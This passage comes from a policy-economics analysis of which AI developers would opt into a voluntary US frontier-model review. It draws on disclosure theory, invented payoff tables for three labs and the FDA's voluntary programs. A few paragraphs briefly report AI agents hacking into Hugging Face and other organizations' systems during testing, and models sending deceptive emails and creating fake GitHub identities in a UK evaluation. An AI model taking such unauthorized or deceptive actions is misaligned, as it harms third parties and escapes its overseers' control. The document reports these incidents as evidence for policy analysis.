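All of these models assume that the audience understands why companies stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had revealed, if anything. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so full unraveling did not occur. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much senders withheld depended on those beliefs.

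A small amount of such credulity matters a lot when a regulator places heavier burdens on more capable models. Suppose the regulator's estimate for a silent model puts a weight of 20 percent on the overall average of 50 and 80 percent on the true average of the silent group. With a disclosure cost of 10, the threshold above which developers stay silent drops from 80 to about 67. The silent group grows from the top fifth of developers to the top third, because the regulator underestimates the group's average capability and so burdens its members less.

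Officials are likely to be more suspicious than volunteers in laboratory experiments, and they deal with the same few companies repeatedly. But to correct their mistakes, they need to find out afterwards what silent developers were hiding, and they may never find out if a developer keeps its model for internal use.

Evidence from financial markets supports part of the theory. Smith cites research showing that companies frequently redact details from contracts they must file with the SEC, and that managers on investor calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, locations and times. In both cases the audience knows that the company has the information, so disclosure costs are the natural explanation for withholding it.

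Other evidence contradicts the simple models. Managers often disclose bad news, and a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, cited by Smith, found that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often they do it. Possible reasons include fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for honesty. Similarly, Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about Mythos Preview publicized the ability most likely to alarm a regulator. A model in which the regulator is the only audience would not have predicted that.

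### Customers and regulators as audiences

Developers often face both customers who want powerful models and regulators who fear them. In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) analyzed a related problem, in which a company with private information raises money through a financing contract that both investors and an outside party, such as a competitor, can see. The competitor's reaction affects the company's profits. They found that the most plausible outcomes maximize the company's expected profits before financing costs, taking that reaction into account. If profits are higher on average when the competitor is uninformed, investors may have to remain uninformed too.

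In the running example, when customers and the regulator see the same disclosure, a moderate change in the regulator's severity shifts silence from the developers with the weakest models to those with the strongest. Suppose customers reward each point of expected capability with 1, and the regulator imposes a burden of 0.5 per point. Developers still want to look strong, but they gain only half as much from each point, so a disclosure cost of 10 deters them as much as a cost of 20 would without the burden. The silent group grows from those below 20 to those below 40. If the burden is 1.5 per point, developers lose 0.5 per point on balance and want to look weak, so those above 60 stay silent.

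The balance also depends on timing. At launch, a developer has to show customers what the model can do, and officials can see the same demonstrations. During a confidential review before launch, only the regulator learns what it can do. The developer then risks the regulatory burden without any reward from customers, unless the review itself brings sales or access to trusted partners.

Smith's lecture covers two models from 1990 in which a second audience can decide to harm the company. In Darrough and Stoughton's model, that audience is a possible new competitor. When the competitor is likely to enter the market anyway, the established company has little to lose by disclosing, so it does. When the competitor's decision depends on the disclosure, the company may stay silent. In Wagenhofer's model, good news makes an outsider more likely to take a harmful action, and in some equilibria companies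 disclose only moderate values. An AI developer in that position would disclose a model good enough to interest customers but not one powerful enough to trigger intervention.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, applies disclosure theory to AI laboratories. The paper considers a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous and can warn the public. The warning helps defenders fix the problem, but it may also lead a rival to conclude that the laboratory is ahead and to speed up its own research. Ding uses the Mythos announcement as the motivating case and notes that OpenAI's chief executive called its presentation "fear-based marketing".

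In Ding's main numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with dangerous findings are technically advanced. When a rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units of payoff and any other laboratory loses 1. The rival gains from speeding up only if it believes there is at least a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced. When a warning is worth 4 units to the laboratory that issues it, 18.18 percent of the advanced laboratories with dangerous findings report them, compared with 28.28 percent of the others. All of them have equally good evidence of danger, so the difference in reporting reflects technical progress, not risk. The rival speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings. If it always did so, too few advanced laboratories would issue warnings for it to gain from speeding up.

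Paying laboratories more for warnings produces more warnings but can also make an accident more likely. In the example, when the value of a warning rises from 4 to 7, a third of advanced laboratories and half of the others report, and the rival now speeds up after every warning. The extra racing outweighs the benefit of the extra warnings. Compared with having no warnings, warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.0244 percentage points at a value of 4 and raise it by 0.0767 points at 7. The chance is lowest at a value of about 2.5. These numbers illustrate how the model works and do not estimate real behavior.

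Results improve when Ding adds a confidential channel, which lets a laboratory report only to defenders without the rival knowing. A confidential report is worth slightly less to the laboratory, at 3.75. Reporting by advanced laboratories rises from 18.18 to 31.25 percent, and about a third of those reports are confidential. The rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records support for a similar arrangement, in which trusted technical bodies receive details that the public does not. Participants also favored legal protection for those who disclose, because developers may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

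The executive order's confidentiality requirements could offer some of the same benefit by keeping reports from a developer's rivals. But the recipients of Ding's confidential reports only help reduce the danger, while the NSA can label a model and other officials can seek to restrict it. Laboratories in the example stop using the confidential channel once a report through it is worth about 1.8 less to them than a public warning. A developer that expects its report to delay a launch could easily value confidential reporting that much less.

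## Which developers are likely to come forward, and which to stay away?

Most economic models of disclosure treat companies as alike except for the information they hold. AI developers also differ in how good their safeguards are, how closely officials watch them and how much they trust the government. A simple rule brings these differences together. A developer opts in if:

program benefits + expected penalty avoided > delay and compliance cost + expected loss from restrictions

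The expected penalty avoided is the cost of a sudden government intervention, such as a forced withdrawal, multiplied by how much cooperating lowers the chance of intervention. The expected loss from restrictions is the cost of any limits officials impose because of the review's findings, multiplied by the chance that they impose any. Nobody outside the companies knows these amounts, so the following examples use invented numbers in arbitrary units.

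### Three labs and what would change their minds

Suppose a prominent lab with strong safeguards expects benefits of 40 from the program. It would lose 200 from a sudden intervention, and cooperating cuts the chance of one by 25 percentage points, which is worth 50. If it joins, it would lose 30 to delay and compliance, and it sees a 20 percent chance of losing 200 to restrictions that result from the review, an expected loss of 40. Its expected gains of 90 exceed its expected losses of 70, so it joins.

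A second prominent lab is the same except that its safeguards are weaker, so it puts the chance of restrictions at 50 percent. Its expected loss from restrictions is 100, and it does not seek the designation.

A small lab that officials hardly watch expects benefits of only 20. An intervention would cost it 50, since it has fewer sales to lose, and cooperating reduces the chance of one by just 10 percentage points. The review has only a 5 percent chance of leading to restrictions. But the paperwork and delay cost the lab as much as they cost the others, so it stays out too.

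| Lab | Program benefits | Penalty avoided | Delay and compliance | Loss from restrictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent, strong safeguards | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 | Joins (90 against 70) |
| Prominent, weaker safeguards | 40 | 50 | 30 | 100 | Stays out (90 against 130) |
| Small, little watched | 20 | 5 | 30 | 2.5 | Stays out (25 against 32.5) |

The next table gives the value at which each lab would change its decision if one number moved and the other three stayed put.

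| Lab | Program benefits | Penalty avoided | Delay and compliance | Loss from restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent, strong safeguards | Below 20 | Below 30 | Above 50 | Above 60 |
| Prominent, weaker safeguards | Above 80 | Above 90 | No value is low enough | Below 60 |
| Small, little watched | Above 27.5 | Above 12.5 | Below 22.5 | No value is low enough |

An instant, free review would not bring in the lab with weaker safeguards, because it would still lose 100 from restrictions and gain only 90. The industry's campaign to shorten the review from 90 days to 30 therefore did little to attract such developers. A promise never to restrict its model would not bring in the small lab, which would still lose 30 and gain only 25, but a simpler application might. A stronger threat of intervention would bring in the small lab only if cooperating cut its chance of intervention by more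 than 25 percentage points, so officials would have to watch it about as closely as they watch the giants.

### Why the direction of selection can change

The example assumes that cooperating protects both prominent labs equally. A lab with weaker safeguards probably already faces a higher chance of intervention, so it may have more to gain from cooperating. If cooperating cut that chance by 50 percentage points instead of 25, it would reduce the lab's expected penalty by 100. The lab would then join, because its gains of 140 would exceed its losses of 130. Weak safeguards can therefore push a developer either away from the program or towards it.

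Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) studied this problem in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. They assumed that customers differ only in their chance of an accident, which they know and insurers do not. High-risk customers want more insurance at any given price. A single policy for everyone cannot last, because a rival can attract the low-risk customers by offering slightly less cover on better terms. If the market settles at all, high-risk customers buy full cover at a high price, and low-risk customers accept partial cover at a low price. The low-risk customers are worse off than they would be without the high-risk customers, who gain nothing from this loss.

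The result changes if people also differ in how much they dislike risk. Suppose fire insurance costs $1,000 and a fire would do $10,000 of damage. One homeowner has a 5 percent chance of a fire and another has an 8 percent chance, so their expected losses are $500 and $800. If each would pay $300 more than that for peace of mind, they value the policy at $800 and $1,100, and only the riskier one buys it. Now suppose the safer homeowner is safer because anxiety led them to install smoke alarms. They would pay an extra $700 for peace of mind, while the relaxed neighbor would pay an extra $100. The policy is then worth $1,200 to the safer homeowner and $900 to the neighbor, so only the safer one buys it.

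De Meza and Webb (2001) analyzed the second pattern in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*. In their model, people who tolerate risk take few precautions and are not keen to insure, but some do so anyway because careful customers keep premiums low. A tax on insurance drives these reckless customers out and can leave everyone better off, although this result depends on insurers having administrative costs.

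Real insurance markets show both patterns. Finkelstein and McGarry (2006) studied American insurance for long-term care, such as nursing homes. People who privately expected to need care bought more of it, but so did cautious people, who were less likely to need care. The two effects roughly canceled out, so people with the insurance looked no riskier as a group than people without it.

Careful developers resemble the anxious homeowner, because the caution that makes them invest in safeguards also makes them value outside testing. If they are the ones who join, the program will attract the safe participants an insurer would want but miss the risky models the government most needs to see. Rothschild and Stiglitz's assumptions lead to a better outcome for the government, because if a review offered real protection, the developers with the most to fear would want it most. But the evidence that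 a review protects anyone is weak, so for now it looks more likely that careful developers will join and risky ones will stay away.

### Capability, safeguards, visibility and relations with the government

A more capable model increases both what a lab gains by joining and what it loses. Suppose each lab trains a model that doubles its benefits, the penalty it could avoid and its expected loss from restrictions, while delay and compliance still cost 30. The lab with strong safeguards now gains 180 and loses 110, so it has more reason to join than before. The lab with weaker safeguards gains 180 and loses 230, so it is further from joining. Even the small lab would join, with gains of 50 against losses of 35. Officials could enroll many very capable models and still miss the most dangerous one, because greater capability makes developers with good safeguards more likely to join and those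 with poor safeguards less likely.

The framework also sorts developers by capability before any of them chooses whether to take part. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework concentrates on the top products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. High average capability among participants would therefore be weak evidence of which developers volunteered.

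Safeguards affect a developer's decision only if the developer believes officials will reward them. The export controls of June 2026 gave developers reason to doubt this, since Fable 5 had more safeguards than Mythos 5 but stayed offline longer. If the lab with strong safeguards came to think its chance of restrictions was above 30 percent, it would stay out as well.

Visibility mostly changes the penalty for staying away. Officials know who the leading developers are and can see when one is about to launch. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the framework as a system of "soft compliance". In Ji's view, a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. The remark appears in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.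 If Ji is right, nearly all the best-known companies will take part whatever their safeguards, and most of the self-selection will happen among companies that officials are not watching.

A developer's relations with the government can affect its decision more than the quality of its safeguards. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. This case is hypothetical, but a developer that fears it will expect larger losses from the same review. If the lab with strong safeguards thinks hostile officials would double its chance of restrictions to 40 percent, it expects to lose 110 by joining and stays out. A lab with weaker safeguards and friends in the administration might halve its own estimate to 25 percent, expect to lose 80, and join. Officials who took absence as a sign of poor safeguards would then wrongly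 conclude that the second lab had the better safeguards.

A developer can also be on good terms with one agency and bad terms with another. While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply chain risk, the NSA had exceptions that let it use versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. The agency was testing the defenses of American military networks and the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's export controls. A developer deciding whether to show the NSA a model therefore has to predict how other departments will react, and the NSA cannot make promises on their behalf.

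### Which model, and when?

A developer can opt in for some models and not others. The White House order lets companies ask about "model(s) under development" without obliging them to bring the strongest one, so a company can submit the model it expects to do best in the review and hold another back. Google, for example, said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). That is evidence that Google cooperated on one model, but outsiders cannot tell from it how Google treats its other models.

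A model that a company keeps for its own use may never come up for review, because the order ties the 30-day window to a planned release. Such models can still do harm. OpenAI has confirmed that its models hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Nolan reports that OpenAI's security researchers traced the episode to early May, when AI agents were evaluating an unreleased model.

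Developers can also influence what officials see by choosing when to join. Suppose the lab with weaker safeguards waits until it has improved them. Waiting raises its delay and compliance cost from 30 to 35 but cuts its chance of restrictions from 50 to 25 percent. It now gains 90 and loses 85, so it joins. The government has one more participant, and the model it tests is safer than the one the lab's staff were using some weeks earlier. The officials' request for near-final models encourages developers to wait in this way.

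Two companies with identical models and safeguards could reach different decisions, depending on who in each company decides. Sales managers with launch targets mind the delay most, while a security team may welcome a second opinion and lawyers may worry about what a written finding would mean in court.

### Choosing not to measure

A developer can also avoid learning what its model can do. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied this choice with a seller who can test a product's quality, while buyers cannot see whether the seller has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers are suspicious of a seller who publishes nothing, so the seller tests the product and publishes the result. If the law instead requires sellers to publish any result they have, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller who publishes nothing has not tested. The seller may then prefer not to test, so a duty to disclose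 can leave buyers knowing less than they would without one.

Shavell (1994) added that information costs money to acquire and that the cost differs between sellers. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers therefore cannot tell whether a silent seller has bad news or never investigated, as in Dye's model. Sellers also have a strong reason to investigate, because they can publish good news and hide bad news. A duty to disclose weakens this incentive because sellers can no longer hide what they find.

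Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a thorough test would show dangerous hacking ability. The test costs 5. The developer loses 100 if officials learn of a bad result and gains 20 from reassured customers if it can show a clean one. If it must share the result, testing brings 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 − 5 = −21 on average, so it does not test. If it can withhold a bad result and officials do not punish silence, the average rises to 0.7 × 20 − 5 = 9, so it tests.

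The executive order doesn't require developers to share test results, which by this reasoning removes one motive for staying ignorant. But developers can still avoid learning whether their models are covered. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, so a developer can be sure only if officials tell it. A developer that never asks can truthfully tell its customers and investors that it doesn't know of any covered frontier model in its possession.

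The largest companies are unlikely to be totally ignorant of their models' hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' systems during testing. These companies also have a reason to measure hacking ability, because they can sell it to defenders. A large developer is more likely not to know the upper limit of its model's ability, because its testers can stop early or give the model little computing time. Small developers may lack the staff to test properly, which outsiders can't distinguish from a decision not to know.

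Outsiders with access to a model can discover what its developer doesn't know about it. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and key safeguards turned off. It counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including deceptive emails and fake identities on GitHub, according to Nolan. A developer that expects outside tests soon therefore gains little by not testing its model first, while one that plans to keep its model private could stay ignorant for much longer.

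### Does a designation shame a developer or advertise its model?

Taking part in a program can itself signal something about the participant, as central banks know from emergency lending. Through its discount window, the US Federal Reserve lends to sound banks that are short of cash. Banks have long avoided it because they fear that others will take borrowing as a sign of weakness, a reluctance known as stigma.

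Armantier and coauthors (2015) measured how much banks would pay to avoid that impression during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Federal Reserve had begun auctioning loans in addition to lending through the discount window, and banks could use the same collateral for both. A bank that cared only about cost would never bid above the discount window rate, yet many did. They estimated the average premium at about 0.44 percentage points, or roughly $370,000 on a one-month loan of $1 billion. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the premium rose to 1.26 percentage points. In a later laboratory experiment, Armantier and Holt found that stigma is hard to remove once a lending program has acquired it.

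Borrowing from the discount window may make a bank look weak, but the designation officially confirms that a developer's model is among the most powerful in the world, a trait many customers want. A developer might instead be embarrassed if its model did not qualify. A company that has advertised its model as state of the art would then have a reason not to seek the designation, even though officials would have nothing to fear from that model.

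The designation may put off foreign buyers, as Hammond warned, and a cautious business may read it as a sign of danger. Customers could also mistake it for a certificate of safety, and smaller labs worry that they would then lose business to reviewed models.

Suppose advertising accounts for 15 of the 40 units of benefit to the lab with strong safeguards. If the label instead loses the lab 10 units through reduced trust, its benefits fall to 15. It would then gain 65 in total and lose 70, so it would stay out. A label that works as an advertisement helps the government by drawing in the most capable developers, while stigma would drive them away.

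So far neither effect can be large, because the government has published no list of participants or covered models. Companies can reveal their own participation when it suits them, as OpenAI and Google did. A developer also attracts little suspicion by joining a program that all its main rivals have joined. The Federal Reserve's auctions probably carried less stigma for the same reason, since many banks bid at once.

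### Developers that were not invited

A developer can weigh up the program only if it knows the terms. In August 2026 smaller and open-source labs complained that officials were settling those terms with a few dominant companies. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms bend the rules to their own advantage. Its signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, so the complaint did not come only from competitors with something to gain.

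The exclusion was less complete than some complaints suggest. Forlini reports that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August 4 meeting alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. 高 counts more than ten companies there and notes that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned together for open-weight models. Reflection AI, a startup that builds open-weight models, attended a May briefing on the planned order with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026).

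Still, when officials leave some companies out, the result can look like self-selection. Suppose that 10 of the small lab's 30 units of delay and compliance cost come from working out terms that invited companies already know. If it had the framework's text, it would gain 25 and lose 22.5, so it would join. Officials might conclude from its absence that it had something to hide or did not care about security, when it stayed out because they had withheld the framework.

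Nolan found that even companies working with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit one or what would happen if they did. Some people thought excluding these models would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others expected those companies to lose customers. Both could be right, since a company might launch sooner but sell less. If a developer cannot join, we can't infer anything about its model or its caution from its absence.

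Chinese developers are missing for a different reason. The framework relies on companies that want to work with the US government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese open models. American officials can test open models like these themselves, but not a closed model that a Chinese company keeps to itself. Changing the American program's benefits or burdens is unlikely to bring such a model in.

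## What do the FDA's voluntary programs show about who takes part?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long invited companies to tell it about products they may lawfully sell without its approval. Nearly every developer of genetically engineered crops does so, while most cosmetics went unlisted until Congress made listing compulsory. Participation for food ingredients is somewhere in between. The food ingredient program is also the closest parallel to the AI framework, because a company judges its own product and then decides whether to ask officials if they agree.

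### How a company clears its own ingredient

Since 1958, American law has required FDA approval for new food additives, but it exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). Vinegar and baking powder are the usual examples, but a newly developed plant extract or protein can also qualify if public evidence supports its safety. A company can decide for itself that a substance is GRAS, using its own staff or a panel of experts it pays, and start selling it without informing anyone.

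A company that wants the FDA's view can send it a notice setting out the evidence. GAO's *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, describes the process. FDA officials encourage companies to meet them before submitting a notice, and a company may drop the idea if the officials think its evidence is too weak. A team of reviewers examines each notice that is submitted. The target is to finish within 180 days, but reviewers met it for only 44 percent of notices from 2005 to 2008.

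The FDA ends its review with one of three letters. A "no questions" letter means the FDA does not dispute the company's conclusion, but it is not a formal approval. An "insufficient basis" letter means the FDA rejects the evidence. The third confirms that the FDA stopped its review at the company's request. The company may sell the ingredient during the review and after any of these letters, unless the FDA takes separate action.

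The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a rule the agency proposed in 2026, counts 1,215 completed notices between 1998 and March 2025. Of these, 961 led to a "no questions" letter, 231 were withdrawn and 23 were rejected, which makes withdrawals ten times as common as rejections.

For *Generally Recognized as Secret*, a report for the environmental group NRDC, Neltner and Maffini (2014) obtained correspondence that helps explain this pattern. Reviewers often told a company that they would reject its notice unless the company withdrew it. The FDA publishes its reasons for a rejection, which puts off buyers, but it did not publish the concerns that led to a withdrawal. One company phoned to ask whether it could withdraw its notice to avoid a negative letter, and later asked whether it could still sell the product if it did. The official said yes both times.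 However, many companies come back with better evidence, and the report identified 54 that had withdrawn notices and later obtained a favorable final review.

Other companies carry on without a notice. Quincy Biosciences, which makes the memory supplement Prevagen, withdrew its 2015 notice after the FDA raised questions and now describes the product as "self-affirmed GRAS", according to *Secret GRAS*, an analysis by the campaign organization Environmental Working Group.

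Reviewers also have to avoid driving companies away. One reviewer wrote that the FDA could not require anything under a voluntary program because "we don't want to frighten anyone away", then explained what evidence a company would normally need. Officials reviewing AI models under a voluntary framework could feel the same pressure.

### How many ingredients does the FDA never hear about?

FDA officials told GAO that they could not estimate how many ingredients companies had cleared without a notice, and GAO gave no total either. GAO interviewed one international food company that makes about five such decisions a year, mostly for new uses of familiar ingredients.

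The most widely quoted estimate, 1,000 undisclosed ingredients, comes from a 2011 paper by Neltner and coauthors. Nobody could count the ingredients directly, so the estimate is an informed guess based on interviews with people in the food industry and a review of public notices and reports. It excludes ingredients in common use before 1958 and flavorings that the industry's trade association had evaluated.

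The FDA now treats that figure as a minimum and assumes a range of 1,000 to 3,000. At the midpoint of 2,000, the 1,309 notices filed by March 2025 would make up about 40 percent of the total, compared with 57 percent at 1,000 and 30 percent at 3,000. These percentages are rough because a company that withdraws a notice and tries again files two notices for one ingredient.

A larger number sometimes cited in the same debate counts chemicals the FDA has not reviewed, even if it knows about them. In FoodNavigator's *Self-affirmed GRAS under fire again* (2012), Neltner said that more than 3,000 of about 10,000 chemicals added to food had never gone through an FDA review. The FDA can know about unreviewed chemicals because the flavor industry, for example, publishes the names of those its panel has cleared.

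In a 2014 report, NRDC tried to name specific ingredients. It started with 398 chemicals from 163 companies, drawn from a consulting firm's database, trade-show contacts, and notices that companies had withdrawn or the FDA had rejected, and asked the companies for their safety documents. NRDC classified 275 chemicals from 56 companies as undisclosed, including 218 from companies that never replied.

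Most of this total comes from three Chinese companies that did not reply. They account for 193 of the 275 chemicals, and one of them accounts for 154. Without those three, 82 chemicals from 53 companies remain. A company that did not answer a campaign group's email may still have good safety documents. Four companies offered to share theirs if NRDC signed a confidentiality agreement, but NRDC declined and counted them as undisclosed too.

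EWG's newer list contains 111 substances, 49 of which also appear as ingredients in a government database of food labels. But a label that lists "mushroom extract" does not show which company made it, and the FDA may have received a notice for one company's version but not another's. EWG also acknowledges that an ingredient on its list is not necessarily harmful.

### Are the undisclosed ingredients riskier?

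Neltner and Maffini argue that the ingredients companies don't submit to the FDA are probably riskier, on average, than the ones they do. About one in five completed notices had ended in withdrawal or rejection, and companies presumably submit the ingredients they feel most confident about. If so, this would be adverse selection by risk.

Some of the withdrawn notices were weak. One company proposed adding theobromine, a stimulant found in cocoa, to foods including bread and cereal. It estimated that people would consume more than five times the amount its own consultant considered safe. After the company withdrew the notice, researchers found theobromine listed in more than 20 food products, but they could not tell who had supplied it.

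The most serious known case involves tara flour, an ingredient for which the FDA never received a notice. In 2022 the agency received about 400 reports of illness linked to the flour, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026). Officials learned of the danger only after people fell ill. The case shows that a voluntary system can miss a dangerous ingredient, but not how common dangerous ingredients are among those never disclosed.

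Companies' own explanations suggest that they often have other reasons for not notifying the FDA. About 20 told NRDC why they had not sent a notice. Their most common worry was that the FDA would post details of their product and manufacturing process online, where competitors could copy them. Others mentioned the cost or the delay, even though they could have sold the ingredient during the review. Some had misunderstood the law. Most of these reasons are what economists call disclosure costs, which can deter the maker of a safe ingredient as easily as the maker of a dangerous one. However, a company with a weak safety case would be unlikely to admit it to a campaign group, so the answers probably understate that motive.

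Commercial incentives also affect which companies take part. Officials and industry representatives told GAO that a "no questions" letter helps a supplier sell to food manufacturers, some of which prefer or require ingredients that the FDA has reviewed. A supplier whose customers don't ask for the letter has less reason to seek one. Companies that make packaging materials usually choose a different FDA notification program because it gives them exclusive rights in the market. Neither incentive is necessarily related to risk.

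For its cost estimates, the FDA assumes that undisclosed ingredients and their makers resemble those in its files. This may be practical for budgeting new paperwork, but it ignores the possibility that companies that don't notify the agency differ from those that do. If undisclosed ingredients failed as often as notified ones, about 420 of an estimated 2,000 would end in withdrawal or rejection. If they failed twice as often, about 840 would. The FDA can't tell from its files which number is closer.

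Supporters of the voluntary system reply that officials can find and remove a bad ingredient without a notice. Carvajal and McColl (2014), in *Setting the Record Straight on GRAS*, point out that manufacturers must declare ingredients on the label and that NRDC had little trouble identifying products and companies. The FDA can also act if experts do not generally recognize an ingredient's use as safe, without having to prove that it has hurt anyone. When the agency announced an investigation into caffeine in food, several companies stopped distributing their products.

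GAO was less confident, because a food may contain dozens of ingredients and investigators struggle to trace an illness to one of them. FDA officials told GAO in 2010 that GRAS ingredients generally pose a low risk. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that the agency had since addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms.

### The proposal to make notices mandatory

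In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), directed the FDA to explore ending undisclosed GRAS decisions. The agency published a proposed rule on August 11, 2026, and the public can comment until December 9. Notices remain voluntary for now. If the FDA finalizes the rule, companies would have to comply about 20 months after the final version is published. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a serious legal challenge. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* notes that the FDA is also abandoning its long-held view that mandatory notices would consume too many resources.

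The rule would require companies to notify the FDA but would let them start selling before it answers. For ingredients already on the market, a company could use a short form that names the substance and its uses but includes no safety data. In *A Regulatory Mirage*, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) object on behalf of Consumer Reports that this would leave the safety of existing ingredients unexamined. A company that had withdrawn a notice could use the short form if it gave the notice's file number, but a company whose notice the FDA had rejected could not. A company that had withdrawn just before a rejection would therefore keep some of the advantage of withdrawing.

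Even so, the proposed rule would put a company in breach if it didn't submit a notice. Arnold & Porter note that a company can currently avoid creating any public record by not submitting one. Haynes Boone's *Your Review and Input is Needed* (2026) finds no new direct penalty, but officials would consider the breach when deciding which ingredients to investigate.

### Cosmetics before and after 2022

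Cosmetics are a rare case where we can see what a voluntary program missed. From the 1970s, the FDA ran a register in which companies could list their factories and the ingredients of their products. Companies had little reason to join, since they faced no penalty for staying out, and FDA rules treated it as misleading to suggest in advertising that registration meant official approval. A registered cosmetics company had almost nothing to show its customers, unlike a supplier with a "no questions" letter.

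The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act (MoCRA), which became law in December 2022, made facility registration and product listing compulsory. The FDA closed the voluntary register in March 2023 and began enforcing the new requirement in July 2024. By the agency's counts, the voluntary register had held roughly 35,000 active product listings, and the mandatory one held about 590,000 in January 2025. The number of registered facilities rose much less, from about 5,000 to about 9,500.

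Listings grew roughly 17-fold while facilities less than doubled, so much of the gap in listings may have come from companies that had registered but listed only some of their products. An AI developer that submits one model to the government and withholds others would create a similar gap. Participation would then look much higher when counted by company than by model.

The law only partly explains the increase. The new register includes products used only by professionals, such as salon treatments, which the old one left out. Online sales had also made it easier for small brands and foreign companies to enter the market. MoCRA also made reports of serious reactions mandatory and gave the FDA power to order recalls, which gave companies more reason to comply. But the new total is still incomplete, because the law exempts many businesses with average annual sales below $1 million. The old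 participation rate was probably low, but dividing the old total by the new one would not give the actual rate.

The comparison also can't show whether the unlisted cosmetics were more dangerous. That would require comparing the safety records of products that companies listed voluntarily with those of products listed only after the law changed. Companies did not have to report serious reactions before MoCRA, so the older records are too sparse for a fair comparison.

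### Why crop developers nearly always consult

The FDA's program for genetically engineered crops is voluntary, like the old cosmetics register, but almost every developer uses it. Under a 1992 policy and later procedures, a developer discusses a new crop with officials and sends them a summary of its safety and nutrition data. If the review goes well, the FDA writes that it has no further questions. In January 2001 the agency proposed making consultation mandatory, although it believed that every developer with such a food on the American market had already consulted. It never finalized the proposal.

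Buyers are a large part of why developers consult the FDA. Grain companies mix harvests from many farms, so a customer that refuses one variety may reject a whole shipment. Many American crops are also exported, and the European Union, Japan and China require their own approval of engineered varieties. A developer that has prepared safety data for those governments can consult the FDA with little extra work, and would have trouble explaining to a foreign regulator or a cautious food company why it hadn't.

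Liability adds to the pressure to consult. In 2006, traces of an unapproved engineered rice owned by Bayer turned up in the American harvest, and Japan and the European Union restricted imports. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million. The case showed how expensive an uncleared crop could become, although Bayer had not been selling the rice and so was not avoiding a consultation.

A developer would also struggle to bring a conventional engineered crop to market without officials noticing. The Department of Agriculture oversees field trials of many engineered plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviews those that produce their own pesticides. Gene-edited crops may not fit this pattern, because some fall outside those reviews and laboratories can have trouble telling them from ordinary varieties.

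This program avoids adverse selection because buyers and foreign governments make staying out expensive for nearly every crop developer. A careless developer that wanted to export grain would have much the same reasons to consult as a careful one, so high participation does not show that crop developers are unusually careful.

### Asking how a medical device is classified

A developer that asks whether its model is a covered frontier model is doing what medical device makers have done for decades. American law sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the highest usually needs full approval before sale. Under section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker can send the FDA a description of its product and ask which class and requirements apply. The maker pays a fee of several thousand dollars, and the agency has 60 days to answer. The reply gives the FDA's view based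 on that description and does not authorize the maker to sell the device.

In both systems, a company that asks and gets an unwelcome answer has alerted officials to its product and will find it harder to plead ignorance later. Most device makers can avoid asking by comparing their product with published classifications, so those who ask tend to have unusual products or cautious lawyers. Counting requests would not reveal how many makers had quietly chosen the more convenient class.

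But a device maker has a stronger reason to ask than an AI developer does. If its product needs approval, selling it without approval is illegal even if the maker never asked, so the answer can save it from a costly mistake. The AI order attaches no such duty to the designation, so a developer that never asks avoids a burden that a device maker would face anyway. AI developers also have no published classes to consult, and officials have no deadline to reply.

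### What carries over to AI

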